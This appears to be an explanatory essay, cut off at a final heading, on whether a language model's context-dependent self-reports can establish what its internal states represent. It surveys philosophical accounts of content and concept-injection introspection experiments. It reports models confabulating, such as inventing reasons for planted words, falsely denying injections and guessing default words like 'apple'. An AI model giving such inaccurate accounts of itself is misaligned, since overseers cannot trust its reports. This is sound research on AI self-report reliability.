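# Whether a language model's self-reports can settle what its internal states represent when the reports vary with context

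## What it would mean for a report to settle what an internal state represents

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic, which researchers often describe as holding representations. One pattern of numbers might stand for Paris, and another for the date of a battle. One way to find out what a pattern stands for is to ask the model. A self-report is the model's answer about one of its own states, given as a statement, a rating or a choice among options. Self-reports are easy to collect and already in words, but they often change when only the question or the surrounding conversation seems to have changed. Whether they can establish a state's content, meaning what the state represents, depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as establishing it.

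Suppose a model has read that the afternoon temperature in a town is 30 degrees Celsius, and one of its internal states represents that temperature. A researcher asks the model what the state is about. The model answers "warm" if the conversation has so far listed cold towns, and "cool" if it has listed deserts. When the researcher asks for a figure, the model answers "30 degrees" in both conversations. Someone might therefore conclude that self-reports are worthless if they saw only the adjectives, or reliable if they saw only the figures.

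### Activations, directions, probes and steering

The state in the example is an activation, the long list of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). If a layer has *n* units, the list has *n* entries, and researchers commonly picture it as a point in a space of *n* dimensions. The philosopher Iwan Williams explains this picture in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), using a well-known early finding. In one older network, starting at the point for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led roughly to the point for "queen". A direction is a way of moving through this space. Many researchers suspect that models store properties as directions, so that a point further along a direction corresponds to more of that property.

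That suspicion can mislead in cases like the example. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) compared words for the phases of water, such as hail, slush and fog, with Celsius temperatures, and found no single "warmer" direction in any of the spaces it studied. The step from a colder water word to a warmer one had little in common with the matching step between numbers. A state that simply "stands for 30 degrees" is therefore a simplifying assumption, and real temperature states may be more complicated.

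A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, to predict the logarithm of a numeral's size. The fit was nearly perfect (R² above 0.998, where 1 is perfect) on a dataset that mixed decimals with scientific notation. R² fell to 0.51 on numerals from scientific papers, perhaps because numbers in real papers play many roles and the model represents them in different parts of its activation space. So a probe's reading can also depend on context, which matters when using a probe to check a self-report.

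Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers amplified a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then kept bringing up the bridge.

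None of these tools is the same thing as content. A map of Toronto is made of paper and ink, but its content is a layout of streets. Philosophers call the thing that does the representing a vehicle. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that machine learning researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle (a direction in activation space) and the content (the bridge). The distinction matters here because two activations might differ in thousands of entries and both stand for 30 degrees, so a change in the numbers isn't necessarily a change in content. Identical activations may also differ in content. Chalmers describes Hilary Putnam's argument that a person on a planet where some other clear liquid fills the oceans would mean something else by "water", even with the same inner states as someone on Earth. If Putnam is right,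 content depends partly on a system's surroundings, and inspecting the activation alone could not reveal all of it.

### What gives a state its content

A report can be right about what an internal state represents only if there is a fact about what the state represents. Philosophers have several accounts of what that fact consists in, most of which they developed with people and animals in mind.

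Fred Dretske's account, from 1981, starts with information: a state represents what it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the usual measure, the mutual information between two variables:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here *H(X)* is the average surprise in learning the value of *X*, and *H(X | Y)* is the average surprise left over for someone who already knows *Y*. Seeing smoke makes a fire less surprising, so smoke carries information about fire. But the measure is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke, and nobody thinks fire represents smoke.

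The disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is more serious. Suppose a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off. The state then correlates with dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and correlation alone gives no reason to say that it represents dogs and misfired rather than that it represents the wider class and responded correctly. Similarly, the temperature state might respond to "30 degrees", to "86 Fahrenheit" and now and then to "30 per cent humidity", and correlation alone doesn't show that the humidity response is a mistake.

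According to Ruth Millikan, as Landau and Keren summarise her, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because such states guided successful behaviour in the past. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man, produced by accident when lightning strikes. Swampman has no history, so on Millikan's account his states have no content, although he behaves exactly like the original. Nicholas Shea's later version (2018) accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but holds that they gain it as he learns from feedback. That change also allows for content in language models, which were trained rather than evolved.

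Shea gives weight to the later processes that consume a state, which suggests checking whether later layers use the temperature state to recommend a light shirt, rank the town against others, or convert to Fahrenheit. A process that multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32 can only work on a value in degrees, not on a category such as "warm".

According to another family of accounts, based on resemblance, a set of states represents a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams's example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mostly in one location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and in several models of route-planning the brain runs this network offline to find a short path. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar in language models, where activity along certain dimensions follows the order of historical events.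 Williams warns that structural resemblances are everywhere, and argues that a resemblance can ground content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. Finding states inside a model that are ordered from cold to hot would therefore be only a first step towards showing that they represent temperature.

Davidson and Daniel Dennett come at the matter from outside. An interpreter considers everything a system does, and the right contents are those that make the best overall sense of it. Davidson allowed his interpreter only behaviour. David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the subject, and Chalmers adapts the idea to neural networks by supplying the computational facts: the weights, the activations, the inputs and outputs, with facts about the environment where needed. His goal, propositional interpretability, is to recover whole attitudes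 and not just concepts, since a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. On this approach a self-report is one more piece of behaviour for the interpretation to fit. (Some philosophers would let reports help constitute the content, a proposal that invites a charge of circularity.)

Chalmers describes a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough on its own to explain what a state represents. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use works better for those concepts but leaves many cases undecided. Yetman's proposal draws on both. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour toward the feature that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the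 state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman proposes that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary.

An experiment on the board game Othello shows how the information a state carries and the way a network uses it can together indicate what the state represents. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play, then trained probes to read from its activations which tile lay on which square. According to Chalmers, when researchers alter the activations so that the probe's reading of a square changes from black to white, the network chooses moves that suit a white tile there. The information in the activations and the network's use of it are evidence for the same content, and neither depends on a self-report. A self-report is judged against roughly this standard of evidence.

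### Three claims in the word "fix"

The claim that a report settles what a state represents can mean any of three things, some much stronger than others.

The most ambitious sense is constitution, in which the report makes the state represent what it does, much as parents make a name their child's by choosing it. If the temperature state worked this way, it would stand for 30 degrees because the model said so, and it would be hard to explain how the model could ever be wrong. On the informational, functional and structural accounts, reports don't determine content this way, except insofar as reporting is one of the things a system does with a state.

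In a weaker sense, a report settles a state's content by identifying it. Something other than the report may determine the content, but anyone who has the report can work out what the content is. Evidence is weaker still, since it only makes some contents likelier than they were before. Let *C* be the content and *R* the report, over some range of states and contexts. Reports are evidence of content if the mutual information *I(C,R)* is greater than zero. They identify it only if the conditional entropy *H(C | R)* is zero, meaning that the report leaves no uncertainty about the content.

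Experimenters often test whether reports index content, which is a little different from either of these. Reports of a given type index content if, across contexts, they differ exactly when the content differs. They fail to do so if different contents get the same report, or if one content gets different reports. Only the first failure prevents identification. If the model had said "30 degrees" in one conversation and "86 Fahrenheit" in the other, its reports would not have indexed the content, but either one would have identified it.

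Researchers can test whether a model's reports sort its states in the same way as its use of them does. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) classified language models' prepared states by the estimate a model gave and, separately, by how it continued and later revised. In smaller models, the two classifications did not match. Telling a model a rate changed its estimate but not its continuation, while showing it a record changed its continuation but not its estimate. The classifications matched more closely in larger models. The estimates of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, both from Alibaba, also followed a shown record, and the continuations of Qwen3.8-27B also followed a told rate. If use determines content, the smaller models' reports failed to track that content. The evidence of improvement with size comes from very few models, but it is a reason not to assume that the failure is permanent.

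### A causal condition on reports

A report can also be accurate without being caused by the state it describes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) excludes such cases by defining a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the state or mechanism to the report.

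Comșa and Shanahan apply it to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of doing so. They think the account most likely imitates the many human descriptions of writing in the training data. The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature set low, Gemini Pro 1.0 estimated that it was "relatively low" and cited the consistency of its recent answers. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting had shaped the text on which the model based its estimate. The ability was fragile, since the same prompt did not produce an accurate report when the temperature was high.

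Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require much more in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They require privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The sampling-temperature case looks weak by a similar standard, because an outsider could make the same guess from the same output. They also require that the model represent its own state as a state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything, because a report can vary with a state without being about that state.

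*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that put activations into words, draws a similar distinction, following Paul Grice. Smoke means fire because fire causes it, whereas the sentence "there is a fire" means fire because a speaker meant it that way, and only the sentence can be false. The paper endorses the view that a self-report is evidence of a state only if it is about that state as well as causally linked to it. That seems too strong for evidence in the ordinary sense, since smoke is excellent evidence of fire. But if a report is also about the state, we can treat it as a claim that is true or false. A report with only a causal link can still be useful once someone has worked out which states go with which reports.

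In the temperature example, "warm" and "cool" could both meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because each may accurately describe a 30-degree town given the list it appears in, and the state may help cause each report. So a report can be introspective by this definition without identifying what the state represents.

### The argument from variation

Real reports do shift. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task along with a tool that had a soothing description and no effect on the task. On average their ratings of how aversive things were fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale right after they used it. *Don't Ask* (2026) points to other work in which personality measurements of models change with the order of the questions and with the conversation's history. From findings like these one can build a general argument:

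1. A model is in the same state, with the same content, in two contexts.
2. It gives different reports about that state in the two contexts.
3. If reports of this type indexed content, they would differ only where the content differed.
4. So reports of this type do not index content.
5. So no report of this type can settle what the state represents.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4, but the move from step 4 to step 5 is the weak point. The Fahrenheit case shows that reports can vary with context and still identify content, provided that no two contents ever share a report. Reports could also fail to identify content and still be good evidence of it. The argument counts against constitution only if step 1 is accepted. If each report made the content what it was, different reports would bring different contents and step 1 could not be true, so a believer in constitution will reject step 1.

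The premises need as much scrutiny as the logic. A difference between two reports has four possible explanations, each requiring quite different follow-up work.

The state itself may have changed, in which case step 1 is false and the model may have been right both times. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises the possibility that what a model represents as factual can change within one conversation. Szeider's design held the task fixed but not the activations, and Szeider accepts that the ratings might accurately reflect an internal state that the framing had changed. Steering doesn't completely remove this doubt, because adding the same vector *v* to activations *a* and *b* produces *a + v* and *b + v*, which are different states whenever *a* and *b* differ.

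The report may also have followed something other than the state. After a list of freezing towns, the model is likely to call almost any other town "warm", whatever the temperature state represents. Researchers can test this by changing the state while keeping the conversation the same. If the model still says "warm" when the state represents minus 20 degrees, colder than every town on the list, then the answer didn't depend on the state.

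The reports may also be compatible. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, whose babysitter can truly call him quite tall although he is short for a human being. Similarly, "warm" and "cool" can both be true of 30 degrees, each relative to its own list, and "30 degrees" conflicts with neither because it answers a different question. People's ratings of weight and size also depend on the comparison set. On that paper's account, the speaker's intention generally settles the comparison class. Since it is doubtful whether a model has intentions, someone interpreting its report would probably have to infer the comparison class from the conversation, and might choose the wrong one.

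The content may also be indeterminate. Some later processes might treat the state as representing 30 degrees and others as representing "hotter than the rest", with neither reading being the correct one. Chalmers allows for something like this in the case of belief. When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, he suggests that the model may lack a stable belief and have "some sort of context-relative beliefs", which he compares to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing in people. Conflicting reports are weak evidence of indeterminacy, since they are just as likely under the other diagnoses. One would need to show that the later processes themselves treat the state in different ways.

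### The temperature example in numbers

Some arithmetic makes the compatible case more precise. Suppose that the adjective depends on the quantity

$$r = \frac{s - m}{d}$$

where *s* is the temperature that the state stands for, and *m* and *d* are the mean and the spread of the temperatures in the conversation. Positive values come out as "warm" and negative ones as "cool". This is a toy, and real models may do nothing of the kind.

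| State's value *s* | Context mean *m* | Context spread *d* | Report *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | +2 |
| 30 | 40 | 5 | −2 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | +2 |

The rows for 30 degrees show opposite reports for the same value. This variation would be harmless by itself, but the row for 20 degrees has the same report as the 30-degree state among cold towns. Someone who knows only that *r* is +2 therefore can't tell whether the state represents 20 or 30 degrees. Someone who also knows *m* and *d* can calculate the value from *s = m + rd*, which gives 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 for the cold towns and 40 − 2 × 5 = 30 for the deserts.

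One can also calculate how much information is lost when the context is unknown. Let the state stand for 20 or 30 degrees with equal probability, and let the context be (10, 10) or (0, 10), also with equal probability. The 20-degree state then gives a report of 1 or 2, and the 30-degree state gives 2 or 3. A report of 1 or 3 reveals the state. A report of 2, which occurs half the time, leaves both states equally likely. On average, the report alone removes half of the one bit of uncertainty about the state, and the report together with the context removes all of it. In this case *r* alone is evidence of the state's content but is not always enough to identify it.

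Even the adjectives alone can narrow down the temperature. If "warm" means that *r* is at least 1, the answer among the cold towns implies a temperature of 20 or above. If "cool" means that *r* is at most −1, the answer among the deserts implies 35 or below. Together, these seemingly contradictory reports place the value between 20 and 35. This assumes that the state stayed the same between the conversations, which the reports can't confirm.

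This is because the model could give the same reports even if the state represented different things in the two conversations, rather than 30 degrees in both as stipulated. The model might convert temperatures to relative values early on, so that the state holds *r*, which is +2 among the cold towns and −2 among the deserts. It could then choose the adjectives directly from *r*. When the researcher asks for a figure, it could work backwards from *r* and the context to get 30 both times.

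A researcher could distinguish the two arrangements by copying the activation from the cold-town conversation into the desert conversation, changing nothing else, and asking both questions again. If the state holds the temperature itself, the model should answer "cool" and "30 degrees". If it holds the relative value, the model should answer "warm" and "50 degrees" (40 + 2 × 5).

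## Asking a model to name a concept planted in its activations

Copying an activation from one conversation to another can show how a model uses it, but the researcher still has to work out what it represented. It would be easier to start with a state whose origin the researcher knows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried this by adding a vector associated with a particular word to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and then asking the models what they noticed. He calls the method concept injection.

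Concept injection also avoids a problem that undermined some other tests. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model short descriptions of actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the labels for new descriptions. The model did well, which seemed to require access to its activations. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that received only the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the model has processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model when the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unconnected to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. So the model may just have been classifying the descriptions. In concept injection, the text is the same with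 and without the injection, so the model can't identify the concept from the text.

### How an injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the activation *a* at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The researcher does the same for many other words and subtracts their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{others}}$$

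The subtraction should remove whatever these prompts have in common and leave what is distinctive about bread. To inject the result, the researcher gives the model an unrelated prompt and adds the vector to its activations *h* at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey used 50 random words and tried a range of layers and strengths. He started each injection just before the question and continued it throughout the reply.

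In the prompt, the researcher explained that some trials would include an injected "thought", then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without that last condition, a model could write "bread" and then infer from its own words that the concept had been injected.

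The injection has to be about the right strength, because models usually fail to report weak injections and very strong ones take over the reply. For example, a strong injection of "dust" made the model describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the 20% is hard to explain by guessing, but the models still failed on most trials. In one failed trial, after "ocean" was injected, the model denied any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

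Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more inclined to say yes by asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Yes answers did not increase. He also tested whether a model might claim to detect something because doing so lets it talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let the model name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

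The results were much weaker when the prompt didn't explain the set-up. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Lindsey also tested a self-report that doesn't mention injections. He gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it called the word an accident. He then repeated the exchange with the bread vector added to the activations for the sentence, before the planted reply. The model now accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it, although the reason was so odd that it then backed away. Across 50 such pairs of sentence and word, injecting the matching concept reduced these disavowals more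 than injecting a random one did, but injecting it after the planted reply did not reduce them. The answer to "did you mean that?" therefore depended partly on the model's earlier activations, not only on whether the word suited the sentence. Injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and the layer that had worked best for naming concepts was ineffective here, so the two reports probably rely on different mechanisms.

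Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the state's influence on the description doesn't run through the model's own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has internally registered something about its state before describing it, and isn't just translating the state into a word.

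Comșa and Shanahan's definition covers roughly the first two criteria. Their example of a model estimating its sampling temperature would fail the internality criterion, because the model based its estimate on text it had already written.

Lindsey gives an indirect argument for metacognitive representation, which he doesn't claim to have shown directly. A bread vector may push a model to say "bread", he argues, but it has no obvious tendency to make the model answer "yes" to a question about injections, so that answer seems to take an extra step. This is a reasonable argument about detection, but a much weaker one about naming, since the push towards "bread" may be all that naming requires.

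### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined this gap in two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, and scored detection and naming separately.

| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
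|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Qwen's peak rates, 54% for detection and 14% for naming, come from different layers. The detection rates leave out incoherent replies. The grader accepted related words ("cold" would count for "snow"), so strict matching would probably give lower naming rates.

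Some of the detection is doubtful too. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked whether another model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it reported injections in itself more often than it made either claim. At some layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in the other model, which Lederman and Mahowald had earlier taken as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in that reading after they lengthened the question about Qwen to be closer to the length of the question about the other model. At early layers, Qwen's reports of injection in itself then fell to levels similar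 to those for the other model, so prompt length seems to have produced much of the gap.

Qwen answered "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong identifications, and both models tended to guess words that were more common, concrete and pleasant than the injected ones. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if detecting an injected concept gave the models access to its content, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. The lenient grading weakens this argument slightly, because the grader counted near misses as correct. But correct answers were still rare, so near misses can't have been common.

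"Apple" may be a common wrong guess partly because it is Qwen's default word. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen only to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gave it 0.01%, but "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald don't explain why.

A change in the conversation also affected naming more than detection. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said, for example, "Bread" for no reason. Qwen's largest gain in correct naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. There were still no false positives, so the stray word alone didn't lead the models to report an injection.

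### Where the right word comes from

Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write words about bread, just as amplifying the Golden Gate direction made a model keep mentioning the bridge. In Lindsey's set-up, the vector is still present when the model names the thought, so the model is more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything about its own state. The resulting sentence would look exactly like a correct introspective report.

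Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. If Qwen identifies the concept at the same time as it detects the injection, stopping then should have little effect on either report. If Qwen names the right concept because the injection continues while it answers, it should still detect the injection but name the concept less often.

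For injections at layers 50 to 90, stopping the steering changed detection little but sharply reduced mentions of the correct concept. For injections at layers 20 to 40, it made no significant difference to the mentions. This matters because Qwen's reports about itself stood out most clearly from its reports about another model at layers 20 to 35. The experiment is good evidence that steering supplies the right word at later layers, but it doesn't establish where the few correct answers at early layers came from.

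The timing of the answers gives some further evidence about those early layers. With the injection left on, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct answers appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald think the model falls back on a default word unless the steering is strong enough to override it. The delay supports their account, but it could also mean that the model works out the content slowly.

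### Choosing from a list after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a model during the first exchange of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model with 64 layers. A language model of this kind stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens, so any trace of the concept had to come from those stored results.

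The answers to a yes-or-no question depended heavily on the prompt. With no background information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. But the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

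Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested naming by giving the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asking for the number of the injected one. They repeated each trial with the list in five different orders. Injecting a vector for bread might make the word "bread" more likely, but there is no particular reason it would make "7" more likely, especially when bread is item 7 in one list and item 2 in another. To get the number right, the model has to match some trace of the injection to an item on the list.

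The numbers did carry information about the concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The answers supplied 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits under the best of 24 combinations of question and background text. In that best case the remaining uncertainty was

$$H(C \mid R) = 3.17 - 1.66 = 1.51 \text{ bits},$$

which is about the same as choosing between three equally likely concepts. So these reports were evidence of which concept the researchers had injected, without generally identifying it. The average also conceals large differences. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

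It is debatable whether these numbers measure reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would choose at that point. The information peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then dropped before the output, so the figure of 1.66 bits describes an answer available inside the model shortly before the end, which was more informative than the answer it would have printed.

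Lederman and Mahowald object that a lingering effect of steering isn't the same as recognition of it. The effect might just make one item on the list stand out, as a word someone has just heard stands out on a page. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. But the list does rule out the simpler explanation that the vector makes the model output the concept's word, which was the main problem with asking the model to name the concept without a list.

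Yes-or-no detection was at chance on the prompt that worked best for naming, whereas Lederman and Mahowald had found detection without naming. Across the 24 prompts, naming and detection tended to rise together in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (a correlation of 0.68), but they were not significantly correlated in two larger models. Naming therefore seems unlikely to be just a harder version of detection.

### What happens inside the model

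In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Google's Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. They looked at features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained tool picks out from the model's activations. Some features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and so allow the model to answer yes.

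Macar and colleagues tested the gates by restoring 200 of them to the values they have without an injection. This reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the subject. Restoring the gates reduced success at this forced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while forced naming improved towards the late layers. They find that improvement unsurprising, since a bread vector added near the output can easily make the model write "bread".

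This helps explain how a model could detect an injection and then guess "apple". Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", but different carriers act on the same gates. By the time the signal reaches the gates, much of the information about the subject may no longer matter. The injected concept still affects whether the model says yes, although the yes doesn't reveal the concept. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments".

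The default "No" seems to be largely a product of training. Gemma's base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the assistant version, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that no concept was injected.

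In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked models to locate an injected concept rather than name it. They injected the concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none, and the model answered with a label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on its own earlier words and they didn't need a second model to grade it. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position between 44% and 66% of the time on average, where random guessing among the positions would give 10%. These figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that had worked best in calibration.

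Zou and colleagues then studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. In one test, they combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3% to 5% of the time.

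Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole attention layers made little difference to detection, so the two circuits don't match component for component. The difference may come from the tasks, since reporting a position requires the model to carry information from that position to the end of the prompt.

A correct answer in the position task contains no information about the concept, because injecting either "bread" or "snow" at position 6 calls for the answer "6". These models can accurately report where their activations were changed, but the task doesn't test whether they can identify the concept. Even these position reports varied with the answer format. With no injection, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time when the digits used as labels were in order, but only 13% of the time when the same digits were shuffled.

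### Whether a simple detector could produce the same reports

The simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined would pass many of these tests. They also devised an experiment to see whether models can tell an injection from other oddities. In their "gaslight" condition, they leave the activations unchanged but write in the prompt that the model is obsessed with a concept. A model that specifically detects injections should report no injection here.

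Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. Singh and colleagues then added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had changed, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They add that a model might pass even this test by using a simple detector. A model would provide better evidence if it used the signal as information about its own processing, for example by becoming more cautious in its answers.

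Lindsey can respond that he defines introspective awareness by what the model can do and explicitly allows for shallow mechanisms. But his fourth criterion requires the model to represent the state as a state, and his evidence for that is indirect, so the objection has some force against him. Lederman and Mahowald can accept most of the objection. They conclude that models detect an anomaly and then make up the content, and they regard this as a kind of introspection that people may share.

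Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that their model shows "intervention reporting", and acknowledge that they haven't tested whether it can distinguish an injection from a manipulation of the text. One of their results supports Singh and colleagues. The model did about as well when the question wrongly described the intervention as retraining, which suggests it couldn't identify the kind of change it was reporting.

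Macar and colleagues can answer that the mechanism they found is more complicated than a threshold on one quantity. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and steered along the difference between them, in one direction and then the other. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which couldn't happen if detection depended on a single direction. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but a complicated mechanism may still only detect changes without introspecting. Zou and colleagues reject this contrast between detection and introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

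Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "introspection". That matters less for whether a model can report what its states represent, because nine simple detectors, each connected to its own answer, could identify nine concepts perfectly without any self-monitoring, while a model that does monitor itself might detect only that something was odd.

### What the origin of a vector leaves open

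In the naming experiments, researchers score a report by comparing it with the word they used to make the vector. That word identifies the vector's origin, which may differ from what the vector represents. Lindsey records the activation just before the model starts talking about bread, so the resulting vector could represent either bread or being about to talk about bread. His explanation of the planted reply relies on something like the second reading, since he suggests that the vector may lead the model to treat "bread" as a word it had planned to say.

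The vectors may also contain things that have little to do with their words. Macar and colleagues compared 500 concept vectors and found that the largest difference among them seemed to run from factual knowledge to confusion and ambiguity. If the bread vector includes some of this, a model that reported a feeling of certainty might be describing it correctly, but the grader would mark the answer wrong. Grading is even harder for the negatives of concept vectors, which Lindsey also tested. Opus 4.1 detected these about as well as the originals, and named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern. It probably made these answers up, but they can't be checked because nobody knows what the negative of a bread vector should represent.

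Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked that their vectors had the expected effect on what the model wrote. When they applied the cat vector during generation, the model began talking about cats. But when they injected it earlier, removed it, and then asked for a number from the list, the model never chose the number for cats. Perhaps the trace left in the stored results no longer represented cats, or perhaps it did and the question didn't elicit it. Knowing how the researchers made the vector doesn't help decide between these explanations, because they made it the same way for both tests.

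## Ratings and self-descriptions that change with the conversation

In concept injection, researchers know where a state came from because they put it there, but most states that people ask models about arise by themselves. If a model rates its happiness at 6 and a few turns later at 7, the ratings alone can't show whether the state changed or only the answer did. To find out, researchers have tried measuring the state separately, holding the model's task fixed, and asking about an intervention whose effects they have already recorded.

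### Rating a mood over ten turns

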